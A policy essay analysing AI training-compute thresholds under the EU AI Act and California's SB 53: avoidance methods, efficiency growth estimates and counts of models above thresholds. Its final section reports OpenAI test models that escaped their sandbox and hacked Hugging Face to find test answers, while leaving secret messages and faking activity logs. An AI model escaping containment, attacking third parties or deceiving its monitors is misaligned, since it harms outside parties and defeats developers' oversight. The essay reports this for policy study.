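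Pistillo and Villalobos also worried that a developer might train a "teacher" model above the threshold, never release it, and sell only a smaller model distilled from it. This would not work very well under California's SB 53, because training the teacher makes the company a frontier developer whether or not it releases the model. A large company would still need a framework, though the distilled model would need no release report. But if the teacher belonged to another company, the developer of the distilled model would have no duties under SB 53.

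A developer can also enlarge an existing model by adding untrained parameters and training it further. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, this saves between 20 and 76 percent of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. The EU guidelines require the developer to count the compute used to train the smaller model toward the total, but that does little to offset the saving. In one experiment, training the smaller model took 1 percent of the total compute.

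Developers can reduce training compute the most by letting a model compute for longer when it answers a question. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. The reductions go further in mathematics and programming but usually level off in other areas. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives an example in which a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^27 after a ten-thousandfold increase in compute per answer.

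This is an expensive way to avoid a law if the model has many users. A model with 50 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, takes about 10^24 FLOP to train and 10^11 FLOP per token to run. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 10^14 FLOP. If the developer uses a thousand times as much, a billion answers take:

10^9 × 10^17 = 10^26 FLOP

After a billion answers, the developer has spent everything it saved by not training a 10^26 model, and each further answer still costs more than it would have with the larger model. A popular chatbot would reach that point quickly. But somebody who wanted help with one dangerous project would need only a few answers and might be willing to pay the extra cost.

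Regulators could add compute per answer to the total, as Pistillo and Villalobos recommend, but the same model would then be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests a lower training threshold, such as 10^24 operations, for models trained to benefit from long computation. Leading models are now generally trained this way, so this would lower the threshold for them a hundredfold.

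### How economists detect avoidance

In 2024 Cohere warned that compute thresholds might encourage developers to game them. Cohere is a developer itself and was arguing against the thresholds, so it had an interest in making this prediction. Economists can test such predictions with a method they have used on tax brackets and labour laws. They estimate how many cases there would be at each size without the threshold, then check whether there are more than expected just below it and fewer just above.

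French labour law is a good example because many of its rules begin at 50 employees. A firm of that size must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and report details of its employment contracts to the government every month. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses tax records from 1995 to 2007 to study how firms responded. The records cover about 2.2 million firms a year, about 200,000 of them manufacturers.

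Small firms are much more common than large ones, and the number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases. In France, there is a bulge between about 46 and 49 employees, then an abrupt drop, and firms remain unusually scarce up to about 59 employees. The United States, which did not have these rules, has no such bulge.

Firms also tended to stop growing just below the threshold. Garicano and colleagues found that 12 percent stayed at exactly 49 employees for two years running, compared with 4 percent at 47 and 2 percent at 52. Firms just below 50 were also more productive than the trend for their size predicts, presumably because some would otherwise have grown larger. Garicano and colleagues estimate that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour. So a fairly modest burden can lead to visible avoidance, at least when firms can stay just below the threshold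 indefinitely.

An AI developer that wants to compete cannot keep its training runs just under a compute threshold for long, whereas a French bakery can stay at 49 employees for decades and avoid the rules that apply at 50. If the developer's training runs grow fourfold a year, they go from 8 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, past a threshold of 10^26, in about four months.

The method also needs accurate figures. Garicano and colleagues estimate that their employment data typically differ from the legally relevant number by about 12 percent. They calculate that a typical error of about 65 percent would make the bulge almost impossible to see, even with all those firms.

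### Looking for a cluster among AI models

The best public data come from Epoch AI, which has identified 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It gives a figure for 25 of them:

| Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Models |
|---|---|
| 10^25 to 2 × 10^25 | 9 |
| 2 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^25 | 10 |
| 4 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^25 | 4 |
| 8 × 10^25 to 10^26 | 0 |
| Above 10^26 | 2 |

Models do not cluster just below 10^26. The nearest model below the threshold is OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 6.4 × 10^25, and the nearest above it is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. But the band just below the threshold is narrow, so few models should fall in it anyway. If models were as common there as in the band from 4 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^25, it would contain about 1.3 models, so a count of zero or three would not be surprising.

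The estimates for GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 4 could also place them on the wrong side of the threshold. Epoch AI gives its GPT-4.5 estimate a middle confidence grade, meaning it could be off by a factor of ten, and thinks Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train.

The list starts at 10^25, so it cannot be used to detect a cluster of models just below the European threshold. Epoch AI names another 22 models that it believes are below that figure but cannot confidently exclude. If developers were avoiding the threshold, there should be a gap just above it, but six models fall between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, including Mistral Large and Inflection-2. This is weak evidence against avoidance, because all six came out before the EU's duties began in August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

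Inflection-2.5, one of the six, would fall on the other side of the cutoff under a slightly different compute estimate. Its developer reported using 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI raised the figure to 10^25 because the model outperformed its predecessor, which had used that much.

Epoch AI estimated several of its compute figures from test scores. When it checked this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. Smaller errors than these would have hidden the bulge in the French firm data, and Epoch AI has only a few dozen models, while Garicano and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of firms.

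Epoch AI's list stops in mid-2025, before California enacted SB 53 and South Korea published its draft threshold. Until then, the main legal duty triggered at 10^26 operations was the reporting requirement in Biden's executive order. That requirement does not seem to have kept xAI from training Grok 3 above the threshold, but this is a single case and the requirement was light.

### Why a model below the line proves little

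Most models below a threshold are there because their developers wanted a smaller model or could not afford a larger one. Smaller models are cheaper to run, and many customers prefer them. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, not far below the EU's threshold. But Meta published a total well above that threshold for Llama 3.1, so it is unlikely to have been trying to avoid the EU's rules.

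A developer may also use less training compute because other methods work better. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models fall below 10^26 FLOP, but a company that had learned to train more efficiently would report the same thing as one avoiding the law. The techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos describe as loopholes are ordinary engineering, and developers would use them even without a legal threshold.

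A change in a developer's training plans would be better evidence of avoidance. If a developer had reserved enough chips for 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP but stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 while the model was still improving, that would suggest avoidance unless it had another reason to stop. Internal planning documents could show this for a single company, and a regulator with investigative powers could ask for them.

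To find a pattern across companies, researchers would need accurate compute totals for models above and below the threshold, which current laws do not provide. SB 53 does not require developers to include training compute in their release reports. Providers in the EU must report their totals to two significant figures, but only once they expect to cross 10^25. The Commission may therefore notice that few models are just above its threshold, but it will not receive the figures needed to identify a cluster just below it. A legislature could fix this by requiring a one-line report from anyone who trains a model with more than about a third of the threshold compute.

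Someone would also have to check the compute totals that developers report, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that neither the EU nor the US has set up an independent technical means of doing so. Regulators could start with cloud companies' billing records, which show how many chips a customer used and for how long. Those records don't cover developers that own their chips, and no single cloud company's records would show the full size of a run that a customer split among several.

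Kumar and Manning expect more than a hundred models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, so there may soon be enough for a rough test of whether developers stay just under the European threshold. The test would be much stronger if the threshold changed. If the Commission raised it to 3 × 10^25 FLOP and a cluster of training runs just below it moved up too, avoidance would be the most likely explanation, because engineers have no other reason to prefer that number.

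## How fast a fixed threshold goes stale

A fixed compute threshold can go stale even if no developer tries to avoid it. It can miss dangerous models as efficiency gains reduce the compute needed to train them, and it can cover unremarkable models as training runs grow.

Researchers disagree widely about how fast the first change is happening. Their main estimates imply that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 seven months to two years from now. The second change may have been slower in 2026 than forecasters expected, but developers publish too little for outsiders to be sure.

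### The same capability from less compute

If developers need g times less compute each year to reach a given capability, then after t years:

compute needed = original compute ÷ g^t

A tenfold fall takes as long as it takes g^t to reach 10. At g = 3 that takes 2.1 years, so a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP would by then need 10^25. At g = 60 the wait is much shorter:

log(10) ÷ log(60) = 0.56 years, or about seven months

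Barnett (2026) gives a range of estimates from 3 to 60 in *The Closing Window*, which examines whether governments could still restrain AI development if they decided they had to. Barnett warns that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip.

The highest rates cannot have held for long. At g = 60, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP when Biden signed his executive order in October 2023 would have taken, three years later:

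10^26 ÷ 60^3 = 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP

One A100 chip running at 40 percent of its peak speed could do that in about six weeks, and nobody trains anything like a frontier model that way. Even g = 10 gives 10^23 FLOP after three years, about 1/200 of the compute used to train GPT-4. The formula is more reliable over one year than over three, and g is probably not constant.

### Where the estimates come from

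The estimate of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted an equation that related how well each model predicted text to its size, training data and date. The date stood in for better methods, which they assumed made a given amount of compute more effective by the same factor every year. That factor was about 2.8, so the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months. Over the whole period, compute became about 22,000 times as effective.

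The equation assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Ho now calls this "clearly false" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and accepts that correcting it could make the growth rate up to nine times slower. With updated data, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 64. Other people have reached similar central figures in other ways. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a guess of about 4 from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about 3 based on the falling price of using open models.

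The estimate of 60 comes from Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI also employs Barnett, and Scher has helped draft a proposed international ban on training above a compute threshold. Scher used Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages ten common tests. For each of several scores on the index, Scher picked out the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. A line through those models shows how fast the minimum compute fell.

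The lines have very different slopes. At a score of 50, the minimum compute fell only 2.1-fold a year, but that line is based on two models released five weeks apart. At 45, it fell about 30,000-fold a year, based on six models released within seven months. The median across the lines was 16-fold. An average weighted by how much Scher trusted each line was 57-fold, which Scher rounded to 60. Scher did not fully believe either number and, after considering other research, guessed 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

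Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, argued that a method giving such scattered results was unreliable. Shah also suspected that the result depended on Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, because both were widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and Shah withdrew that objection. But Shah still thought the method overstated progress, because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on tests and newer models often reach a score by computing for longer when they answer.

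Shah and Scher disagreed less about the future. V3.2-Exp, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Shah predicted that a year later some model would reach 65 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a nearly thirteenfold reduction, and Scher also thought this quite likely. Shah added that the drop in compute would overstate the progress in methods. Checking the prediction now would require reliable compute totals for the small models of 2026.

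Ho's own best guess in 2026 is 10, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain (g) | Range | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023, pre-training only | About 3 | 1.5 to 64 | 2.1 years |
| Scher, median | 2023–2025, with some post-training | 16 | 2 to 30,000 across scores | 10 months |
| Scher, weighted average | Same models | 57 | Same | 7 months |
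| Scher, overall guess | The year after December 2025 | 20 | 2 to 200 | 9 months |
| Ho, overall guess | All training | 10 | 2 to 50 | 1 year |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Ho and colleagues left out everything after pre-training, and their data end before developers began teaching models to reason at length. Ho cites an estimate that, on some science and mathematics tests, the first reasoning models brought a gain equivalent to about ten times more compute.

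Scher measured "catch-up" progress, which is how quickly somebody can repeat a known result with less compute. Progress at the frontier is different: it is how much improved methods help a developer trying to do something new. Catching up is probably easier, since the developer knows from the start that the goal is achievable and can train on the outputs of a model that already has the ability.

Catch-up is the better measure for a legal threshold, because the threshold fails if someone can build a model as dangerous as an earlier one while staying below it. SB 53 does not mention the compute used to train a large model that a smaller one learns from, and Scher's method ignores it too. That is a reason to think g is above 3 for this purpose. But the tests in the index measure general ability, and tuning a model to pass them does not necessarily make it better at designing a pathogen.

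There is some evidence about one dangerous ability, hacking. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that GLM-5.3, the best model with downloadable parameters, matched the hacking ability of the leading closed models from six or seven months earlier. This is about as fast as the higher estimates would predict, but it may have little to do with efficiency, because GLM-5.3's developer could have caught up by using more compute.

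### Gains that appear only in large runs

Ho also finds the high estimates suspicious because OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so a tenfold efficiency gain each year would make its methods about a million times more efficient. Ho thinks better training data, including text written by other models, explains much of the difference in efficiency. The rest may come from a few inventions that help large training runs much more than small ones.

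The best evidence for the second explanation comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. To find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain, they removed modern components one at a time from small models of up to 29 million parameters and measured how much more compute a model then needed to predict text equally well. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Even after they included published estimates for changes they had not tested, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

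They then compared two designs over a range of sizes. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the basis of nearly all current language models, and the LSTM is the design it replaced. To reach an easy target, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer. For a harder target it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended both curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023, and got a factor of 352 for the switch to early Transformers. They calculated another 3.7 from a better balance between model size and training data, and 2.6 from everything else:

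352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The first two factors account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both grow with the size of the training run. On this reading, most of the apparent yearly improvement in methods came from training larger models, which let developers get more out of two old inventions.

Ho and colleagues considered this possibility in 2024 but left it out of their main equation because the effect appeared negligible in their data. Gundlach and colleagues have the advantage of experiments, but Ho notes that they extrapolated from runs of at most 10^18 FLOP, and under 10^17 for the LSTM, to about 10^23. The study also ends in 2023, so it does not cover reinforcement learning for reasoning.

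If the finding is right, g depends on the size of the run, and the compute needed for a capability should fall more slowly as that amount approaches the size of small runs. A university group with 10^20 FLOP would have gained far less from a decade of research than OpenAI did. This eases the worry about dangerous models trained on a few chips, but does much less to ease concern about a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP falls below the threshold and is still large enough to benefit from nearly all of the gains.

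*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes an extreme version of the idea. Let A be the quality of the available algorithms and T the training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms help only while A is smaller than T. Once A reaches T, capability is T × T, and further research on algorithms adds nothing until somebody trains a larger model. The compute needed for a capability C could therefore never fall below √C, however good the algorithms became. If AI development worked like this, the compute needed for a dangerous capability would fall some distance below a fixed threshold and then stop falling.

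But the same paper offers another explanation for what Gundlach and colleagues found. Companies were building larger models, so researchers may have looked for methods that suited them. If chips became scarce, or a law made large runs unattractive, researchers could look for methods that work at smaller sizes, though nobody knows how many they would find. Ho observes that models improved over the year before the essay without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if nearly all progress depends on larger runs.

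### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute it takes to train Claude models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and some took considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish credits better algorithms for much of the recent progress and expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research.

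According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), McCandlish later clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning and other post-training. This rules out the easiest way to explain the figures away, that Anthropic had counted only pre-training.

McCandlish did not give totals for individual models. Since the statement covers only "most" of them, the largest may well be above 10^26. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that the Mythos and Fable models are above it, that Opus 5.5 probably is too, and that several earlier Opus models are below it. Outsiders also don't know in what sense the models under 10^26 advanced the frontier. A model that was briefly the best at programming would be less of a problem for the threshold than one that was the best at everything.

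Two days before McCandlish's announcement, EconoTimes reported that leading models take roughly 10^27 FLOP, but it named no model or source. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives a similar estimate, 1.3 × 10^27, and suggests Mythos 5 as the probable example. In September 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI had estimated was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26.

These figures do not contradict McCandlish's, because a few of the largest models could be at 10^27 while most Claude models are below 10^26. Models at or near the frontier would then differ in training compute by more than a factor of ten. A regulator looking only at compute would rank them in the wrong order, or see a large gap between models of similar ability.

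The disclosure also allows a rough check on g. A Claude model that advanced the frontier in 2026 was presumably at least as capable as Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. If it used less than 10^26 FLOP, it needed at most a fifth of Grok 4's compute, no more than 17 months later:

5^(12/17) ≈ 3.1 per year

So the gain between those two models was at least threefold a year, in line with the lowest of the main estimates, and it could have been much larger. But part of the difference may be that xAI trains less efficiently than Anthropic, which is the same weakness Shah pointed out in Scher's data.

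Anthropic could afford larger training runs. Epoch AI calculates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Grok 4 training resources* puts the cost of training Grok 4 at about $490 million, or roughly $100 million per 10^26 FLOP. At that rate, a run at SB 53's threshold would have cost Anthropic about 1 percent of its spending that quarter. Much of that spending goes on serving customers and on experiments, but Anthropic could still have paid for many runs above the threshold. It must therefore have had other reasons to stay below it, possibly including legal duties.

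In March 2025, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be "much bigger", according to Willison (2025). Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so a model could use more than twice that compute and still be under the threshold.

A reputation for efficiency helps Anthropic commercially, and the disclosure supports its campaign for a lower threshold. But McCandlish acknowledged that sharing the information hurts Anthropic competitively, and that a lower threshold might affect it more than most developers, since it believes it trains more efficiently than they do. A regulator could easily check the claim, and several are investigating Anthropic, so an outright falsehood would be risky.

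On the same day, Anthropic published the pre-training loss of its models over time. A limit based on loss would not go stale the way a compute threshold does, because it would not depend on how much compute the developer used. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, warns that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could use that training to make a model much more capable without changing its pre-training loss.

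### More models above the threshold

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval from four to six. Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations was nearly five times the largest known training run in October 2023, but only a fifth of the largest known run by July 2025.

Smaller developers follow. If a developer's largest run is a hundredth of the threshold and its runs grow as fast as those at the frontier, it will reach the threshold after:

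log(100) ÷ log(5) = 2.9 years

Epoch AI lists 33 models, from twelve developers, that had probably reached the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. OpenAI made eight of them and Google six, and the other developers include Mistral, Inflection and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Three of the models, Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3, generate video. Two are above 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4, which came out after the newest entries, would be a third.

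These counts are minimums for late 2026, but efficiency gains also make some of the underlying estimates too high. Epoch AI infers some models' compute by comparing their test scores with those of older models. A newer, more efficient model gets the same score with less compute, so this method overestimates its compute. Epoch AI declined to use the method on Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. The same error could explain why outsiders overestimated the compute behind Claude.

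In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), researchers forecast how many notable models would pass 10^26 FLOP:

| Scenario | By the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 |

They first projected the largest training run of each year from spending, chip prices and the length of runs. Then they assumed that other models' training compute would be distributed below the largest run roughly as it had been since 2010, and counted how many models would exceed the threshold. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, and a single computing cluster costs $200 billion by 2030. In the conservative scenario, investment levels off at $30 billion per cluster.

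A regulator might count more models than this. Epoch AI counts a base model and everything built on it as one model, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which is built on it, share an entry. Epoch also leaves out models that are not notable, which makes little difference near the frontier but much more far below it. Of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP by May 2025, only 156 were notable. This may affect Kumar and Manning's forecast for 2028, because it concerns the European threshold, which is already well below the frontier.

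The public record since then does not show the growth that the median scenario assumed. If the largest training run had grown fivefold each year after Grok 4, it would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, but Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. Developers may have stopped disclosing enough for anyone to estimate their compute. But Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a real pause in the growth of pre-training, which it attributes to a chip shortage and cheaper ways of improving performance. Researchers at Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to resume the trend.

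McCandlish's disclosure suggests that the forecast for 2027 could be too high, at least for Anthropic's share of it. In that case, SB 53 covers fewer ordinary models than expected because developers could get frontier capabilities below its threshold and had less need to cross it.

Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in March 2024 that the EU would have to regulate "far more companies/AI systems" than it had anticipated. He based this on the cost of training runs in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* Allowing for bugs and failed attempts, he estimated that a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $10 million and a run of 10^26 about $104 million. Few companies had spent $100 million on one run, but many had spent more than $10 million. Clark guessed that Mistral's newest model had passed the EU's 10^25 threshold, and Epoch AI's estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP is consistent with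 that.

Clark did not say how many companies the EU had anticipated, so nobody can check the prediction exactly. Twelve developers by the middle of 2025 is more than the handful usually meant by "the frontier", but still not many. The EU's duties apply only to those that offer their models in Europe. The prediction looks more accurate for models than for companies, since a few large developers train most of the models on the list.

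### One threshold wrong in both directions

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, but this threshold already covers some models that are weaker than ones it leaves out. Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, released fourteen months later, took about 3.8 × 10^24, a tenth as much and well below the threshold. In Scher's data, Llama 3.1 scored between 25 and 30 on the index of ten tests, and V3.2-Exp scored 65.9.

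V3.2-Exp can reason at length before it answers, so part of its advantage in this comparison comes from compute that training totals don't include. A high score on general tests also doesn't make a model dangerous, and the Commission could still designate V3.2-Exp if it considered the model dangerous. But the compute threshold is meant to be a proxy for general ability, and here training compute ranks the models in the wrong order.

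SB 53's threshold has the same problem. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, from February 2025, is above 10^26, while some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 are below it. Anthropic would not have to publish a release report for those Claude models, even if it has the duties of a frontier developer.

Moving the threshold cannot put these pairs in the right order. The EU would have to lower it below 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to cover V3.2-Exp, and that would also cover Llama 3 70B, a weaker 2024 model trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Excluding Llama 3.1 would require a threshold above 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which would also exclude more efficient models that are now covered.

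How serious each error is depends on the law's purpose. If lawmakers chose 10^26 because they thought models trained with that much compute would be dangerous, the growth of training runs does little harm. A well-trained model that passes 10^26 in 2026 is more capable than one trained with the same compute would have been in 2023, so it belongs under the law even if twenty rivals have passed the threshold too. The serious error would be missing an efficient model below the threshold. The law would cover too much only if lawmakers had guessed wrong about the danger or a developer had used its compute badly.

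If legislators chose 10^26 to single out the few most advanced developers, the growth of training runs matters much more. A fixed threshold will eventually cover the smaller companies that the California Legislature wanted to spare, although the revenue test exempts them from the heaviest duties. A large company with more efficient training methods can also stay below the threshold and release a more capable model without a report.

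## What California's law did when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to do this, and they were apparently looking for the answers to the test. California's SB 53 had been in force for almost seven months, but the state's Office of Emergency Services concluded that the law did not require OpenAI to report the hack.

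The reporting duty applied only if at least one of the models was a frontier model, trained with more than 10^26 operations. The hack also had to meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident and fall outside an exclusion for certain evaluations. The case is evidence against a high compute threshold if the models were too small, but a lower threshold would have made no difference if they were large enough and the hack failed to meet one of the other conditions.

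### Whether the models were large enough

OpenAI attributed the attack to several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released, according to *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, an article by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED. OpenAI does not seem to have published the training compute of either model.

There is some evidence that at least one of the models was above 10^26 FLOP. Outside analysts already believed that OpenAI had models above the threshold when Newsom signed SB 53, ten months before the hack. OpenAI also published release reports for GPT-5.6. When the Midas Project complained that these reports broke the law, OpenAI reportedly responded by explaining how its safety documents fit together. If GPT-5.6 had been too small for the law, OpenAI could have said so. But Anthropic trained most of its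 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, so a model's abilities are poor evidence of its compute.

One large enough model would have been enough to require a report, because SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, requires a developer to report any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its ...". This would have applied even though the model was unreleased, because the law defines a frontier model by its training. The state's reporting form must also include whether an incident was associated with internal use, so the legislature evidently expected some reports about models that nobody outside the company could use.

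The law is more awkward to apply to a model that is still in training. Suppose OpenAI planned to train the new model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and tested a version saved after 8 × 10^25. OpenAI would be a frontier developer because of its plan. But under a literal reading of the law, the tested version would not be a frontier model, and OpenAI would not have to report an incident involving only that version.

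### Whether the hack was a critical safety incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require an injury, a death or enormous damage:

| Kind of incident | What must have happened | The Hugging Face hack |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's parameters | Death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk materializes | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | No reported harm on that scale |
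| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but no reported injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Materially increased catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit the deception | Arguable |

The hack differed from the catastrophes that worried the legislature only in scale. OpenAI's models carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and escaped their developer's control, and both are on the law's list of ways a model could cause a catastrophe. Damage to data could also count toward the $1 billion, because the law defines property to include intangible property. But Hugging Face did not report a loss near that size.

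Deception is the only kind of incident on the list that might have applied. In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reported for Mission Local that the models' agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. Developers use such logs to see what their models are doing, so faking them looks a lot like deceiving the developer to subvert its monitoring.

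The law also requires that the deception happen "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could argue that the models were only trying to pass a test and did nothing that could have killed 50 people. OpenAI had also deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, so the hack might be weak evidence of how risky the models are when customers use them.

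The state could reply that this part of the definition is about risk, and that a model able to hide its activity, escape and attack another company has shown many of the abilities a far more harmful attack would require. The wording somewhat favours the state, because the legislature required actual harm for the other three kinds of incident but not for this one. But the law gives no baseline for judging whether the risk has "increased", so a company could reasonably have reached either conclusion.

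### The exclusion for evaluations

SB 53's exclusion for safety evaluations appears only in its definition of deception, so KQED overstated it in reporting that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". If a model had escaped from the same test and caused someone's death, OpenAI would have had to report it, provided the model was above the compute threshold.

Even for deception, the exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the use of deception against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure how good the models were at hacking, not to elicit such deception.

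OpenAI could argue for a broader reading because a hacking test involves getting around security controls, but the model was only supposed to get around the controls inside the exercise. The exclusion makes sense when a developer designs a test to see whether its model will lie, because the developer would otherwise have to report the test whenever the model lied. It makes much less sense when the model attacks an outside company that never agreed to take part.

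The exclusion is therefore a weak explanation for why OpenAI did not have to report the hack. KQED's other explanation, that the law covers few incidents that hurt nobody, is much stronger.

### The hearing on 10 August

Two committees of the California Assembly held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity three weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He could have meant the threshold of 10^26 operations or the amount of harm. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. Snow probably meant the harm, since the office's explanation was about the kind of incident rather than the size of the model.

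Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's remark at the hearing is ambiguous in the same way. She said it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the law's "thresholds" when the legislature passed it. If she meant the compute threshold, Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4 suggest she was wrong. Mission Local took her to mean the level of threat at which a company must report an incident. If so, she was probably right, since no AI model was known to have caused harm on the scale SB 53 describes.

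As Mission Local reads the law, the legislature knowingly set the bar for harm so high that no company yet had reason to file a report. The effect is much like that of a high compute threshold, because even a company with a model far above 10^26 FLOP can go for years without having to report anything.

The committees' background paper, the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), says the reporting duty covers incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It leaves out deception, the only kind of incident that might have fitted the hack. It also says the law applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million, although the Assembly had correctly explained in its analysis of the bill a year earlier that any frontier developer must report incidents. The second mistake makes no difference for a company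 as large as OpenAI, but the first could, because officials who relied on a similar summary would have had no reason to ask about faked logs.

Snow also testified before some of the evidence was public. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published their investigation of the agents in late August. The Office of Emergency Services gave its statement to Mission Local after that, but the quoted part does not address deception.

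### The state's own review

Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws in September. The preamble to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents that had worked, "at times independently and at times collectively", to defeat their developers' security protocols. The Government Operations Agency published the review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November, after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services.

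Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said the review found that SB 53 did not apply because the law relies on its compute threshold. That explanation would differ from the one the Office of Emergency Services appears to have given. Anthropic has campaigned for a lower threshold, so McCandlish had a reason to emphasize any criticism of the current one.

The governor's announcement of the review, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), does not say why the law did not apply, and the recommendations it lists fit either explanation. The recommendation to expand incident reporting suggests a problem with the definition of an incident, while the one to set baseline standards for all AI companies suggests a problem with the law's coverage. McCandlish's account is plausible, but the announcement does not confirm it.

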